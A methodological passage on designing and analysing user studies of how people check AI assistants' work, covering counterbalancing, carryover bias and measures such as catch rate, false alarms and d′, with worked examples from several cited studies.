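If a new interface differs from its baseline in three ways, a better score could come from any of them. The baseline should therefore match the new system in everything except the feature under test, and the surest way to do that is to build both from the same parts. Kazemitabaar and colleagues did this by writing their own chat assistant instead of sending participants to ChatGPT. Even so, their chat assistant lacked code editing, which some participants missed.

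A baseline can also leave the most interesting part of a new system untested. *When Should Users Check?* compared checkpoints timed by a model with a single confirmation at the end, which is what most current agents offer. Participants finished faster with the checkpoints, but evenly spaced ones might have saved just as much time. The researchers tested other schedules only in simulations, partly to spare participants the extra trials.

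The right baseline depends on the research question. Comparing the new system with a copy that lacks the new feature shows whether the feature works, while comparing it with the tool people use today shows whether the system is worth switching to. Answering both questions requires three conditions, and therefore longer sessions or more participants.

Participants also need equal training on each system, and giving them equal time does not guarantee that. In the 2024 study, participants practiced with each assistant for 15 minutes. This was plenty for the chat baseline, since most of them already used language models for coding. With the new assistants, they had to learn in the same time how to edit assumptions, switch between the branches their edits created, and use three kinds of side conversation. Researchers can even this out by training each participant until they have found and fixed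 a practice error using the interface's main features, and reporting how long that took.

### One system per person or all of them

In a within-subjects design, each person serves as their own control, so differences between people largely drop out of the comparison. The size of this advantage depends on how consistent people are. Suppose scores vary between people with standard deviation *σ*, and one person's scores with two systems have a correlation of *ρ*. With *N* participants in total, the variance of the estimated difference between the systems is

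4*σ*² / *N* in a between-subjects design

2*σ*²(1 − *ρ*) / *N* in a within-subjects design

If *ρ* is zero, a within-subjects study needs half as many participants as a between-subjects study for the same precision. If *ρ* is 0.5, it needs a quarter as many, for example 20 instead of 80. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2015) describes the same advantage for medical crossover trials, in which each patient receives several treatments in turn. The saving in testing time is smaller, because each participant does twice as many trials.

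In verification studies, *ρ* may be low. A participant who sees only two errors with each system can catch none, one or both, and luck strongly affects how many. Showing each person more errors makes their scores more consistent and the within-subjects design more worthwhile.

Researchers also lose much of the advantage if they analyse the data as though different people had used each system. Li and colleagues reviewed 83 crossover trials of glaucoma treatments and found that 60 presented their results this way.

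Between-subjects designs avoid carryover between systems. MacKenzie recommends them when conditions interfere with each other, such as typing on keyboards with different layouts. In medicine, a crossover trial is unsuitable if the first treatment permanently changes the patient, as a vaccine does. Learning can be just as permanent, since a participant who has discovered that an assistant miscounts words with capital letters will not forget it when using the next interface.

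A between-subjects design is better for studying whether people check without being prompted, because catching one error may lead them to keep checking. It also suits interfaces from which people learn a habit, such as always opening the data behind a result, and studies with a cover story that participants will believe only once. A within-subjects design works well when everyone already knows that checking is their job and the systems differ mainly in how they display the evidence. It may be the only practical option when participants are specialists who are hard to recruit, and it lets people say which system they prefer after trying each.

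### Tasks have to rotate as well

When participants in a verification study use more than one system, they need different tasks for each. Someone who finds an error with the first system would already know the answer if the same task came up with the second. Even someone who missed the error would have read the data and formed an opinion about the result.

Tasks differ in difficulty, often by more than systems do. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, 1 of 12 participants fixed the hardest silent defect and 9 of 12 fixed the easiest. If one system always came with the hard task and the other with the easy one, researchers couldn't separate the effect of the system from that of the task. Each task therefore has to appear equally often with each system. Writing two tasks that look equally hard isn't enough, because a small pilot provides little evidence of how hard they are.

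Bielicke, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *PLanet*, a programming language for describing experimental designs, work through an example. The experiment compared FFL, a language for colouring and labelling formulas, with LaTeX, the standard language for typesetting them. In the first half of the session, participants created two styled formulas, one with each language. There were four possible sequences:

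| Sequence | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | FFL, formula 1 | LaTeX, formula 2 |
| 2 | FFL, formula 2 | LaTeX, formula 1 |
| 3 | LaTeX, formula 1 | FFL, formula 2 |
| 4 | LaTeX, formula 2 | FFL, formula 1 |

Everyone uses both languages and sees both formulas, but nobody does the same formula twice. Across the four sequences, each combination of language and formula comes first once and second once. This design adds some noise, because each person's difference between the languages also includes the difference between the formulas. The formula difference cancels only when researchers average over the sequences.

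In the second half, participants edited two formulas under the same scheme. They always created formulas before editing them, and varying that order would have doubled the number of sequences from four to eight. The study had 27 participants, so one sequence had fewer people than the others. Researchers can avoid this by recruiting a multiple of the number of sequences, such as 28 in this study.

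A simpler scheme keeps the task order fixed and varies only which system is used for each task. The HANSEL study did this with eight tasks and two alternating interfaces.

### Latin squares and why three systems need six orders

With three or more systems, researchers often take the orders from a Latin square, a grid in which every condition appears exactly once in each row and once in each column. Each row is an order for one group of participants, and each column is a position in the session. For three systems, A, B and C, one Latin square is:

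| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | C |
| Group 2 | B | C | A |
| Group 3 | C | A | B |

Each system comes first, second and third equally often, so general practice and fatigue affect all three alike. However, the square does not balance which system directly follows which. B directly follows A in two of the three groups and never directly precedes it. If using A makes people better at checking, B benefits in two groups, while C does not benefit because it never directly follows A.

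A balanced Latin square, also called a Williams square, solves this by making every system directly precede every other system equally often. No such square exists for three systems. If one order is ABC, the order that begins with B must be BCA or BAC. BCA puts B directly before C a second time, and BAC puts C last a second time, so either choice breaks the balance.

Adding a second square with the orders ACB, BAC and CBA solves this problem. Together the two squares contain all six possible orders of three systems, and each system directly precedes every other system twice. Williams (1949) showed in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments* that a balanced design for *n* conditions needs *n* orders if *n* is even and 2*n* if it is odd.

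Four systems therefore need fewer orders than three. Penn State's statistics course page *Definitions with a Crossover Design* gives the example ABCD, BDAC, CADB and DCBA, in which each of the twelve possible neighbouring pairs occurs exactly once.

Readers cannot tell which orders a study used from the term "Latin square" alone. Kazemitabaar and colleagues write that they "fully counterbalanced" their three systems "using a Latin square design". The first phrase suggests six orders and the second suggests three, and their 18 participants could be divided evenly among either number. Bielicke and colleagues found that writing published designs as programs exposed choices that the papers had left implicit. An appendix table with one row per participant would show the orders used and take up little space.

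### Assigning 18 people to three systems and six tasks

Suppose a study has the same dimensions as the 2024 one, with three systems, 18 participants and six tasks always in the same order. Each participant does Tasks 1 and 2 with one system, Tasks 3 and 4 with another, and Tasks 5 and 6 with the last. Using all six orders, three people get each:

| Participants | Tasks 1 and 2 | Tasks 3 and 4 | Tasks 5 and 6 |
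|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | A | B | C |
| 4–6 | A | C | B |
| 7–9 | B | A | C |
| 10–12 | B | C | A |
| 13–15 | C | A | B |
| 16–18 | C | B | A |

In every column, each letter appears in two rows, and each row has three people, so six people use each system on each pair of tasks. Each system is used in 36 of the 108 trials. The order of the systems is also balanced, since six people move directly from A to B, six move from B to A, and the same is true of the other pairs of systems.

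If a study used only the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, with six people in each, six people would still use each system on each pair of tasks. Checking only that count would not reveal that twelve people would move directly from A to B and nobody from B to A.

The participant numbers in the table should not follow sign-up order, since early volunteers may be keener than late ones. Researchers can reshuffle the six orders for every six people they recruit. If someone drops out, the replacement should get the same order.

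When the tasks are in a fixed order, the effect of practice can't be separated from differences in task difficulty. If participants catch 40% of the errors in the first two tasks and 70% in the last two, they may have become better at checking, or the last two tasks may be easier. This doesn't bias the comparison of systems, because each system gets a third of its trials from each pair of tasks. The 30-point rise therefore adds the same amount to all three systems' averages, whatever caused it.

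Researchers who want to separate the effect of practice from that of task difficulty can rotate the task pairs as well. Three task orders (starting with Tasks 1, 3 or 5) combined with six system orders make 18 sequences, one for each participant. Every system is then used with every pair of tasks twice in each part of the session. This needs no extra participants, but the experimenter has to follow 18 different scripts, and to keep the design balanced, anyone who drops out has to be replaced by someone who follows the same sequence.

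### The confirmation study and its three layers of counterbalancing

*When Should Users Check?* had to balance the position of the agent's error as well as the order of tasks and conditions. The researchers first watched eight people supervise real agents. When a result looked wrong, participants usually stepped through the run from the beginning until they found the error. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid everything from that step on. A checkpoint shortens the stretch that people have to search and the agent has to redo, but confirming the work also takes time. The researchers used a model of these times and the agent's chance of error at each step to place checkpoints where the expected total time was lowest.

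The shopping task in the main study shows why the position of the error matters. It had eight steps, and the simulated agent took 20 seconds to redo each one. If step 2 goes wrong and the user finds out only at the end, the agent redoes seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. With a checkpoint after step 4, it redoes only three, which takes 60 seconds. If step 8 goes wrong, the agent redoes one step either way, so the time spent on the checkpoint is wasted. The results would therefore favour checkpoints if most errors came early and confirming at the end if most came late.

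The researchers simulated the agent so that its speed and errors were the same in both conditions, and they modelled the errors on real failures. For example, the agent failed to replace an item that was out of stock, or went to the tomatoes in the cooking game when it needed onions. Across the 48 participants, the researchers counterbalanced three things:

| What varied | How the researchers balanced it |
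|---|---|
| Order of the three kinds of task | A Williams design with six orders |
| Order of the two conditions | Both conditions back to back for each kind of task, with each coming first equally often across the group |
| Position of the error | Early, middle or late in the run (only early or late in the short shopping tasks), and the same in both trials of a pair |

The two trials in a pair had the same structure but different content. For example, one shopping list might contain office supplies and the other fitness equipment. The kind of task and the condition of the one error-free trial also varied across participants.

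Checkpoints saved 13.5% of the time on average, with 17% for shopping, 16% for the game and 7% for image editing. The position of the error mattered more than the kind of task:

| Position of the error | Effect of checkpoints on total time |
|---|---|
| Early | About 29% less |
| Middle | About 2% less |
| Late | 4.5% more |

The overall figure therefore depends on the mix of error positions the researchers chose. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, its first error comes at step *m* with probability *p*^(*m*−1) × (1 − *p*), which shrinks as *m* grows. For the image-editing tasks, the researchers assumed 12 steps and a 91% success rate per step. Among runs with an error, the first error would then fall in the first four steps 46% of the time and in the last four 22% of the time. An equal mix of early, middle and late errors would make checkpoints look less useful than they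 would be with such an agent.

The result also depends on the agent's speed. Waiting for the agent took up 78% of the total time, so a faster agent would leave less time to save. The paper reports sessions of about 15 minutes, but seven trials of the average length would take nearly half an hour, so the recorded times may include simulated work that participants did not have to wait for.

The trials were paired so closely that little besides the confirmation schedule could differ between them. However, a participant who found an early error in one trial might look in the same place in the next. That would help most when participants confirmed at the end, because they had more steps to search, so it could hide some of the benefit of checkpoints. The effect was probably small, because searching for errors took only 9% of the time.

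Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the checkpoints and seven preferred to confirm at the end. One participant said that with a single confirmation, "I don't know which step to check".

### Carryover that counterbalancing does not cancel

Counterbalancing spreads carryover across the conditions, but it cancels carryover only if using the first system affects performance with the second by the same amount whichever system comes first. Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, point out that researchers usually assume this symmetry and cannot verify it in advance.

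Imagine a new interface with which people catch 60% of errors, and a baseline with which they catch 40%. The new interface shows the data behind each result, and people who have used it keep looking at the data afterwards. This raises their catch rate with the baseline to 56%. Using the baseline first teaches people nothing. Half the participants start with each system:

| | Used first | Used second |
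|---|---|---|
| New interface | 60% | 60% |
| Baseline | 40% | 56% |
| Difference | 20 points | 4 points |

The average difference is 12 points, although the true effect is 20. The orders are perfectly balanced, and adding more participants would only make the wrong answer more precise. In general, if earlier use of the baseline changes the new system's score by *c*₁, and earlier use of the new system changes the baseline's score by *c*₂, the average difference is

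true effect + (*c*₁ − *c*₂) / 2

Here that is 20 + (0 − 16) / 2 = 12. The bias disappears only if *c*₁ and *c*₂ are equal.

Ho and Min give a similar example, in which a helpful prompt in the first session changes how participants approach every later problem. They also warn that if a frustrating baseline makes impatient participants quit, those who go on to use the new system will be more patient than average.

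Trust, like skill, can carry over from one task to another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured this in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. They had 240 US adults do three kinds of task with a simulated AI that was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Each participant did ten trials of each kind, with the three kinds in one of six orders. In each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

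Participants carried some of their confidence in the AI from one kind of task to the next, even though an AI that is bad at grammar may still be good at recognising pictures. For every 10 points more confident they were at the end of one task, they began the next about 3 points more confident. If one person ended a task believing the AI was right 90% of the time and another believed it was right 30% of the time, they would start the next task about 18 points apart.

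Part of this link could arise because some people are optimistic about AI in general, though the analysis allowed for stable differences between participants. The random order of the tasks offers stronger evidence. The AI's actual accuracy in the previous task also predicted how confident people were at the start of the next one, but no longer did once the researchers added people's own estimates to the analysis. Accuracy therefore seems to have affected confidence through people's impressions of it. These impressions also affected behaviour, since participants who thought the AI was more accurate were more likely to let it answer.

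The participants used one AI throughout, had constant feedback, and decided whether to rely on it before seeing its answer. When a study compares two assistants, people may carry over less from the first to the second because they know the systems are different. They may still carry over something, since Biswas and colleagues cite an experiment by Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms.

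In a verification study, this can bias the comparison even if both assistants make the same errors. Someone who has just caught four errors with the new interface will be suspicious of the baseline, while someone who missed all four with the baseline will start the new interface trusting the assistant. The baseline therefore gets extra scrutiny when it comes second and the new interface doesn't, so the study underestimates the new interface's benefit. If the assistants work live and one fails more often, participants' impressions will differ even more.

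### Checks and remedies for carryover

Researchers can reduce carryover by having every participant catch a typical error in practice, with both interfaces, before the first trial. Participants then have less to learn from the first system they use. However, the findings apply less well to people who have never seen the assistant fail. Waiting until the end of the session to tell participants which errors they missed also helps reduce carryover.

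In medical trials, a break between treatments, called a washout period, gives a drug time to leave the body. The *CONSORT 2010 statement*, in its reporting guidelines for crossover trials, notes that people can also carry over their reactions to an earlier treatment. In a user study, a night's sleep between conditions removes fatigue, but participants who learned in the first condition that the assistant overlooks refunds will still know it in the second.

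The cleanest check is to compare the systems using only each person's first block of trials. Nobody has used another system at that point, so this is a between-subjects comparison that carryover between systems can't affect. However, in the allocation for 18 people, only six start with each system, and if *ρ* is 0.5, the uncertainty about the difference between two systems is about 2.4 times as large as in the full within-subjects comparison. With tasks in a fixed order, the first block also covers only Tasks 1 and 2. Rotating the tasks removes that limitation.

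Researchers should decide before the study whether the first block or the full data will be the main result, and report both. Li and colleagues note that results are biased when researchers test for carryover and use only the first block if the test is significant. The usual test compares the total scores of people who started with each system. If the better checkers happen to start with the new system, their higher totals will look like carryover. The researchers will then use the first block, where the new system will look better than it is because the better checkers were using it.

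Researchers can look for a rough warning sign by comparing the difference between the systems in the first block with the difference in later blocks. In the invented example, it falls from 20 points to 4. MacKenzie suggests checking whether groups with different orders have different overall scores. In the example, people who start with the new interface average 58%, and those who start with the baseline average 50%. Either pattern can also arise by chance, and researchers can easily miss a real problem in a small study, so a non-significant result doesn't prove that counterbalancing worked.

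Statistical correction doesn't solve the problem of carryover in a simple study of two systems in two orders. According to *A note on misspecification in general linear models with correlated errors*, researchers cannot estimate carryover in such a study without further assumptions. In the paper's simulations, a model that included carryover had no more statistical power than a comparison of the first period alone.

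If researchers ask participants before each block how reliable they expect the assistant to be, they can also use the answers in the analysis. Ho and Min show that adjusting for a measurement like this can remove the bias from carryover, but only if all the carryover acts through what is measured and the statistical model is right. They also advise against adjusting for people's scores in the first block, because doing so can introduce a new bias.

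Designs in which some people use the same system twice in a row provide better information. Ho and Min suggest assigning the second system at random, regardless of the first, so that about half the participants stay with the same one. But those people never use the other system, so they cannot compare the two. With four blocks, everyone can use both. Penn State lists the orders ABBA, BAAB, AABB and BBAA, in which A and B each follow themselves as often as they follow each other. With two interfaces and eight tasks, two per block, researchers could use these orders to estimate the effect of the previous block separately from that of the current system. This works less well when participants learn something they remember for the rest of the session, because its effect doesn't depend only on the previous block.

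If a pilot or common sense suggests that using one system will change how people use the other, MacKenzie advises giving each participant only one. Participants can still try the other system at the end and say which they prefer, because the trials that measure checking are over by then.

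## Measuring whether people verified

Once everyone has a system and a set of tasks, researchers have to decide what to record in each trial. The obvious choice is whether the final result is correct, but that score combines several things that a participant can do well or badly:

| What the participant does | How to measure it | Why a good score can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at the evidence | Logs and recordings of what they open, search or test | They may misread what they find |
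| Recognises that the output is wrong | A verdict on each output, accept or reject | They may reject everything |
| Locates the error | Asking them to mark or describe it | They may be unable to fix it |
| Repairs the error | Comparing the final result with the right answer | They may have redone the task or found the answer by trial and error |
| Is rightly confident | Confidence ratings, averaged separately for right and wrong verdicts | They may catch few errors but know that they are guessing |

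People who do well at one step of verification can do badly at the next. In the *HANSEL* study, participants opened the new tool's evidence pages in all 56 trials but missed or failed to repair about a third of the agent's errors. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, some programmers produced evidence of a bug without recognising it, and others recognised a bug but couldn't fix it. Conversely, one person in the CLIP study repaired a fault without understanding it.

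*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists noticing the relevant cues as a precondition for spotting problems, and warns that a poor interface or too little time can keep people from noticing them. Researchers who record only verdicts can't tell whether people never saw the evidence or saw it and misjudged it. Logs and eye tracking help with this, although a person can look straight at an error and not take it in. Dissanayake and colleagues used eye tracking along with physiological measures.

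The HANSEL study scored only participants' final answers. Asking "Was the agent's answer right?" before each submission would have distinguished people who spotted an error but couldn't fix it from those who noticed nothing. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) separately asked people to flag errors in an AI's reasoning, say whether they agreed with its verdict, and rate their trust in it.

### Catch rate, false alarm rate and reliance

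Two shares summarise a participant's verdicts:

catch rate = wrong outputs rejected / all wrong outputs

false alarm rate = correct outputs rejected / all correct outputs

The simplest definitions of overreliance and underreliance use the same counts:

overreliance = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs = 1 − catch rate

underreliance = correct outputs rejected / all correct outputs = false alarm rate

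Some researchers instead define these terms using what the person thought before seeing the AI's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found that about half used measures of this kind. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), for example, counts only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Overreliance is the share of those cases with wrong advice in which the person switched to the AI's answer.

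The two definitions can give very different figures. Suppose an AI is wrong ten times. In four cases, the participant has already made the same mistake and keeps that answer. In the other six, the participant starts with a different answer, and in two of those switches to the AI's. Overreliance is 6/10, or 60%, by the simple definition and 2/6, or 33%, by the narrower one. The narrower figure measures how often the AI's wrong answer changed the participant's mind, while the simple one measures how often the participant ended up with the AI's wrong answer.

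Verification studies usually have to use the simple definition, because participants receive finished work and have no answer of their own to compare it with. Asking them for their own answer would make them do the task themselves, and it might not improve their checking. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, physicians who had to assess cases independently were no better at overseeing the AI.

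Researchers should report both rates and not just overall accuracy, which 16 of the 22 experiments in the review measured.

### Separating skill from suspicion

An interface can raise the catch rate by helping people tell wrong outputs from right ones, or just by making them more suspicious of everything. Signal detection theory separates these two effects. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

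The theory assumes that every output seems suspicious to some degree. Wrong outputs seem more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, so some correct outputs look worse than some wrong ones. The person rejects any output that seems suspicious enough. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is how suspicious an output has to seem before the person rejects it. Both come from the two rates:

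*d′* = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A *d′* of zero means that the person can't tell wrong outputs from right ones at all. A positive *c* means a leaning towards acceptance, and a negative *c* a leaning towards rejection. (Some papers reverse the sign. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats correct advice as the signal to detect, so its negative values mean acceptance.)

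*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) provides figures for a worked example. It describes an AI judge, also called EduPanel, that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos without it. They then saw its scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each score, and could revise their own. The researchers had changed some of EduPanel's scores by at least two points. They told participants to verify the scores because EduPanel could be wrong, but did not mention the planted errors.

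The analysis covered 26 planted errors and 80 scores that were roughly correct. If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 counts as a rejection, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct scores. Since z(0.44) is about −0.15 and z(0.10) about −1.28,

*d′* = −0.15 + 1.28 = 1.13

*c* = −½ × (−0.15 − 1.28) ≈ 0.72

The experts could tell wrong scores from right ones moderately well, but leaned strongly towards acceptance. Three invented participants, who each judge ten wrong and ten correct outputs, show what the catch rate alone would miss:

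| | Catch rate | False alarm rate | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EduPanel experts | 44% | 10% | 1.13 | 0.72 |
| Suspicious participant | 90% | 56%* | 1.13 | −0.72 |
| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | −1.69 |
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 1.69 |

\* Rounded to match the experts' sensitivity; ten outputs would give 50% or 60%.

The suspicious participant catches twice as many errors as the experts but is no better at distinguishing correct AI output from incorrect output. The participant who rejects everything catches every error but has no sensitivity, meaning no ability to make that distinction.

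### When a leaning towards acceptance is sensible

A neutral criterion doesn't always produce the most correct verdicts. About three quarters of the 106 scores in the EduPanel analysis were correct, so accepting all of them would have produced about 75% correct verdicts. The experts' rates work out to 79% correct verdicts. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, they would have caught 71% of the errors but rejected 29% of the correct scores, so 71% of their verdicts would have been correct.

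The best criterion also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for tests of how well people work with AI. By that formula, a neutral criterion would be about right for the EduPanel scores if missing an error were three times as bad as rejecting a correct score. Researchers therefore need to say which mistakes matter more before they treat a leaning toward accepting or rejecting the AI's work as a fault. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* similarly distinguishes between losses from relying on an AI too much or too little and losses from failing to tell its good advice from its bad.

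An interface can change the criterion, which is how much evidence people need before they give a positive answer, without changing overall accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), accuracy did not differ significantly between several ways of presenting AI support, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence than a control group did.

### What the numbers depend on

The EduPanel rates depend on the researchers' cut-off for counting an agreement rating as a rejection. Including ratings of 3 would raise both rates. Dong and colleagues therefore also report a measure that needs no cut-off, the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen planted error gets a lower agreement rating than a randomly chosen correct score, with ties counted as half. The experts' AUC was 0.77, where 0.5 is what guessing would give and 1 is perfect.

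The experts also caught larger errors more often. They caught 29% of the planted errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. The *d′* of 1.13 is specific to these experts and this mix of errors, so it can't be compared with the *d′* from a study with subtler or more obvious errors.

Small numbers of outputs cause another problem. If a participant catches every error or raises no false alarms, z is infinite. The usual remedy, which Peh and colleagues recommend, is to add half a case to the count and one to the total, so that the catch rate becomes

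(errors caught + 0.5) / (wrong outputs + 1)

Researchers correct the false alarm rate in the same way, which gives the values of 1.69 in the table. However, the correction makes *d′* depend on how many outputs each person judged. Someone who makes no mistakes gets a *d′* of 3.38 with ten wrong and ten correct outputs, but only 1.93 with two of each, as each HANSEL participant saw per interface. In a study that small, the plain counts are more informative than each person's *d′*, and researchers can use a statistical model to estimate sensitivity for the whole group.

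Rejecting an output is also different from changing one's own work. The EduPanel experts revised 21% of their scores when EduPanel's output contained a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise bad output without changing their ratings. But the experts had already given their own scores, so someone who spotted a planted error often had nothing to fix. A study that counted revisions as catches would have made these experts look almost unable to tell planted errors from correct output.

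### Scoring tasks with more than one possible ending

Accept-or-reject verdicts are easy to count, but open tasks, in which people steer the assistant and produce their own result, need rules for cases that are hard to classify. Researchers should write these rules before they see any data, because afterwards it is tempting to choose the interpretation that favours the new interface.

When a task contains several known issues, each gets its own score, so that fixing one of two scores higher than fixing neither. If the experimenter gives hints, everyone should get them in the same words and at the same point, such as after first declaring the task finished. A graded series works well, starting with "Something is still wrong" and only later giving the location. Only issues the participant resolved before the first hint count towards the verification score.

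When a task has several acceptable answers, the answer key should list what a correct result must contain, not one model solution. Peh and colleagues break each requirement into points that a marker can answer with yes or no. If a case fits no existing rule, one person decides it, and the decision applies to all similar cases. In an experiment, that person shouldn't know which condition the result came from. If a language model does the marking, Peh and colleagues recommend one from a different family than the assistant, since models tend to give their own text higher marks.

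When experts disagree about the right answer, researchers can test whether the choice of answer key changes the results. One researcher set the correct scores in the EduPanel study after looking at the experts' ratings and EduPanel's comments. With this key, seeing EduPanel's comments reduced the experts' average error by 0.14 points. Four other keys, calculated only from the experts' original scores, gave reductions of 0.05 to 0.10 points. The AUC was 0.77 or 0.78 with all five keys, so the finding that experts could recognise errors depends less on the choice of key than the reduction in error does.

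A reply of **"insufficient information"** can mean that the participant can't decide, or that nobody could decide from the evidence. The second is a correct verdict when an assistant has made up a figure, as the browsing agent did with the youth price for the aquarium. Participants should have a separate option for each. Suppose someone judges ten wrong outputs, rejects four, accepts two and is unsure about four. The catch rate is 40% if unsure replies count as misses, 67% if the researchers leave them out and 80% if they count as catches. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, reported "not sure" replies separately and left them out of *d′*. Leaving them out is reasonable if they are equally common in all conditions. But if one interface makes people unsure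 about the hard cases, leaving out those replies will make that interface look better than it is.

A participant may change goals halfway through a trial and decide that a different question is more useful, such as what a family would pay at weekend prices. Researchers can still count the participant's verdict on the assistant's original output, but they can't mark the final result against the old answer. They should ask the participant to write down the new goal, and then mark the result against that goal if possible. They should also report these trials separately.

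In Peh and colleagues' method, candidates lose access to the AI after submitting their work, then answer short questions about it. An answer is right if it correctly describes the work, even if the work itself is wrong. In a user study, this distinguishes people who knowingly answered a different question from the one asked from those who never noticed that the assistant had done so.

The rules should also cover which errors to exclude. Dong and colleagues altered 34 scores but dropped eight from the analysis because the experts didn't clearly agree on the right score or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. Dropping such cases makes sense, but it probably raises the catch rate. Researchers should therefore exclude them before the sessions if they can, or report the results with and without them.

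### Measures that interfere with each other

Researchers often want to know how well people check the AI's work, how long they take and what they are thinking. Measuring all three in the same trial can distort some of the measurements.

Thinking aloud slows people down, and it may also make them check more carefully. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) gave people the same decision task online and in person. Most online participants preferred explanations that listed ingredients, but eight of 11 in-person participants, who had to think aloud, preferred explanations with example pictures. The researchers suspect that talking about the explanations made people analyse them more, but this is only a possible explanation because the in-person group was small and consisted mainly of graduate students. A safer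 method is to let people work in silence, then play back the recording and ask what they were thinking, though they will have forgotten some of it.

Hints interfere with completion rates, because they bring nearly everyone to the same result, as in the 2024 data-analysis study.

Time limits penalise careful people, because someone still tracing the source of a suspicious figure when time runs out may get the same score as someone who noticed nothing. In the HANSEL study, correct baseline trials averaged 168 seconds with a standard deviation of 61, so few of them can have come close to the five-minute limit. However, trials in which people ran out of time before finding the answer would be missing from that average. Researchers should report how many trials reached the limit in each condition, and when time runs out they should ask participants for a verdict on the assistant's output.

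Rewarding speed has a similar effect. Peh and colleagues leave time out of their scores because a person who sends the AI's output unread will always be fastest. They report time separately, and only for people who meet the passing standard.

Free access to the web lets participants redo the task instead of checking the assistant's work, so a high catch rate may show that they are good at searching. HANSEL participants used an external browser in 40 of the 42 correct baseline trials, and some reproduced the agent's sorting and filtering step by step. Banning the web would prevent this but also remove people's normal way of checking such answers, so it is better to record the screen and classify each trial as checking, redoing or a mixture. Recchia and colleagues allowed web research but told participants not to use generative AI, because a second assistant might otherwise have done the checking.

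Even the recording set-up can affect the results. HANSEL participants used the interface by remote control in a video call. Six said they had opened pages in a separate browser because the embedded ones were too small to read, and two of them blamed the video call for the small size. These visits would appear in a log as extra checks, although the participants may only have wanted larger text.

### Ratings and behaviour

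Questionnaires are easy to run, and standard ones exist. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), a study of tools that help people judge AI answers, used a three-item scale for trust and the NASA Task Load Index for mental workload. Such ratings measure how people experienced a system, which affects whether they will use it, but they don't measure whether people caught its errors.

Buçinca and colleagues demonstrated this by asking participants to decide from pictures whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on a plate of food. A simulated AI recommended an answer, which was right 75% of the time, and explained it with either four pictures of similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. The 65 participants who got explanations saw each kind for half of the 24 plates.

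| | Example pictures | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Trusted this AI more | 35% | 65% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Most people preferred and trusted the AI that gave lists, although they were more likely to miss its errors. Since there were only two possible answers, anyone who was correct when the AI was wrong had rejected its advice. The results can therefore be read as catch rates of 63% with the pictures and 48% with the lists, a significant difference (p = .01), and false alarm rates of 22% and 19%, which did not differ significantly. These rates give a *d′* of about 1.1 with the pictures and 0.8 with the lists. Participants were also somewhat more willing to reject advice with the pictures, so better discrimination explains only part of the gap in catch rates. Each person saw only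 three errors per kind of explanation, but the researchers repeated the experiment and got the same main results.

Buçinca and colleagues also ran a version with a proxy task, an artificial task that stands in for the real one. In this version, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide instead of making their own decisions. They were equally accurate with both kinds of explanation, and 62% preferred the pictures. The proxy task therefore didn't reveal the difference in accuracy, and it reversed the preference. The researchers suggest that predicting the AI's decision forces people to study its explanations, whereas people making their own decisions can ignore them. Similarly, verification studies that ask participants to find the error in an output force them to study the output, which they could otherwise accept without checking.

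Ratings of ease, control and confidence each have their own weakness as a substitute for accuracy:

- Checking can feel **easy** because the interface brings the right evidence together, or because a tidy summary leaves little to question.
- People can feel in **control** because they are able to edit every step, even if they don't know which step needs editing.
- **Confidence** can rise for wrong verdicts as well as right ones.

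HANSEL participants rated the new tool higher than the baseline for helping them identify potential problems (4.00 against 2.57 out of 5, p = .013). They were also more confident, but not significantly more accurate. A study of Magentic-UI also found that confidence rose without a matching gain in accuracy. A rise in average confidence is an improvement only if it comes from the trials that people got right.

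People's general confidence in their own judgement is an even weaker guide. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports a survey in which 95.4% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that they could evaluate the accuracy of a chatbot's answers. Confidence in particular answers can be more informative, but not reliably. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people using chatbots to look up information, confidence in particular answers matched accuracy on some questions but not on others.

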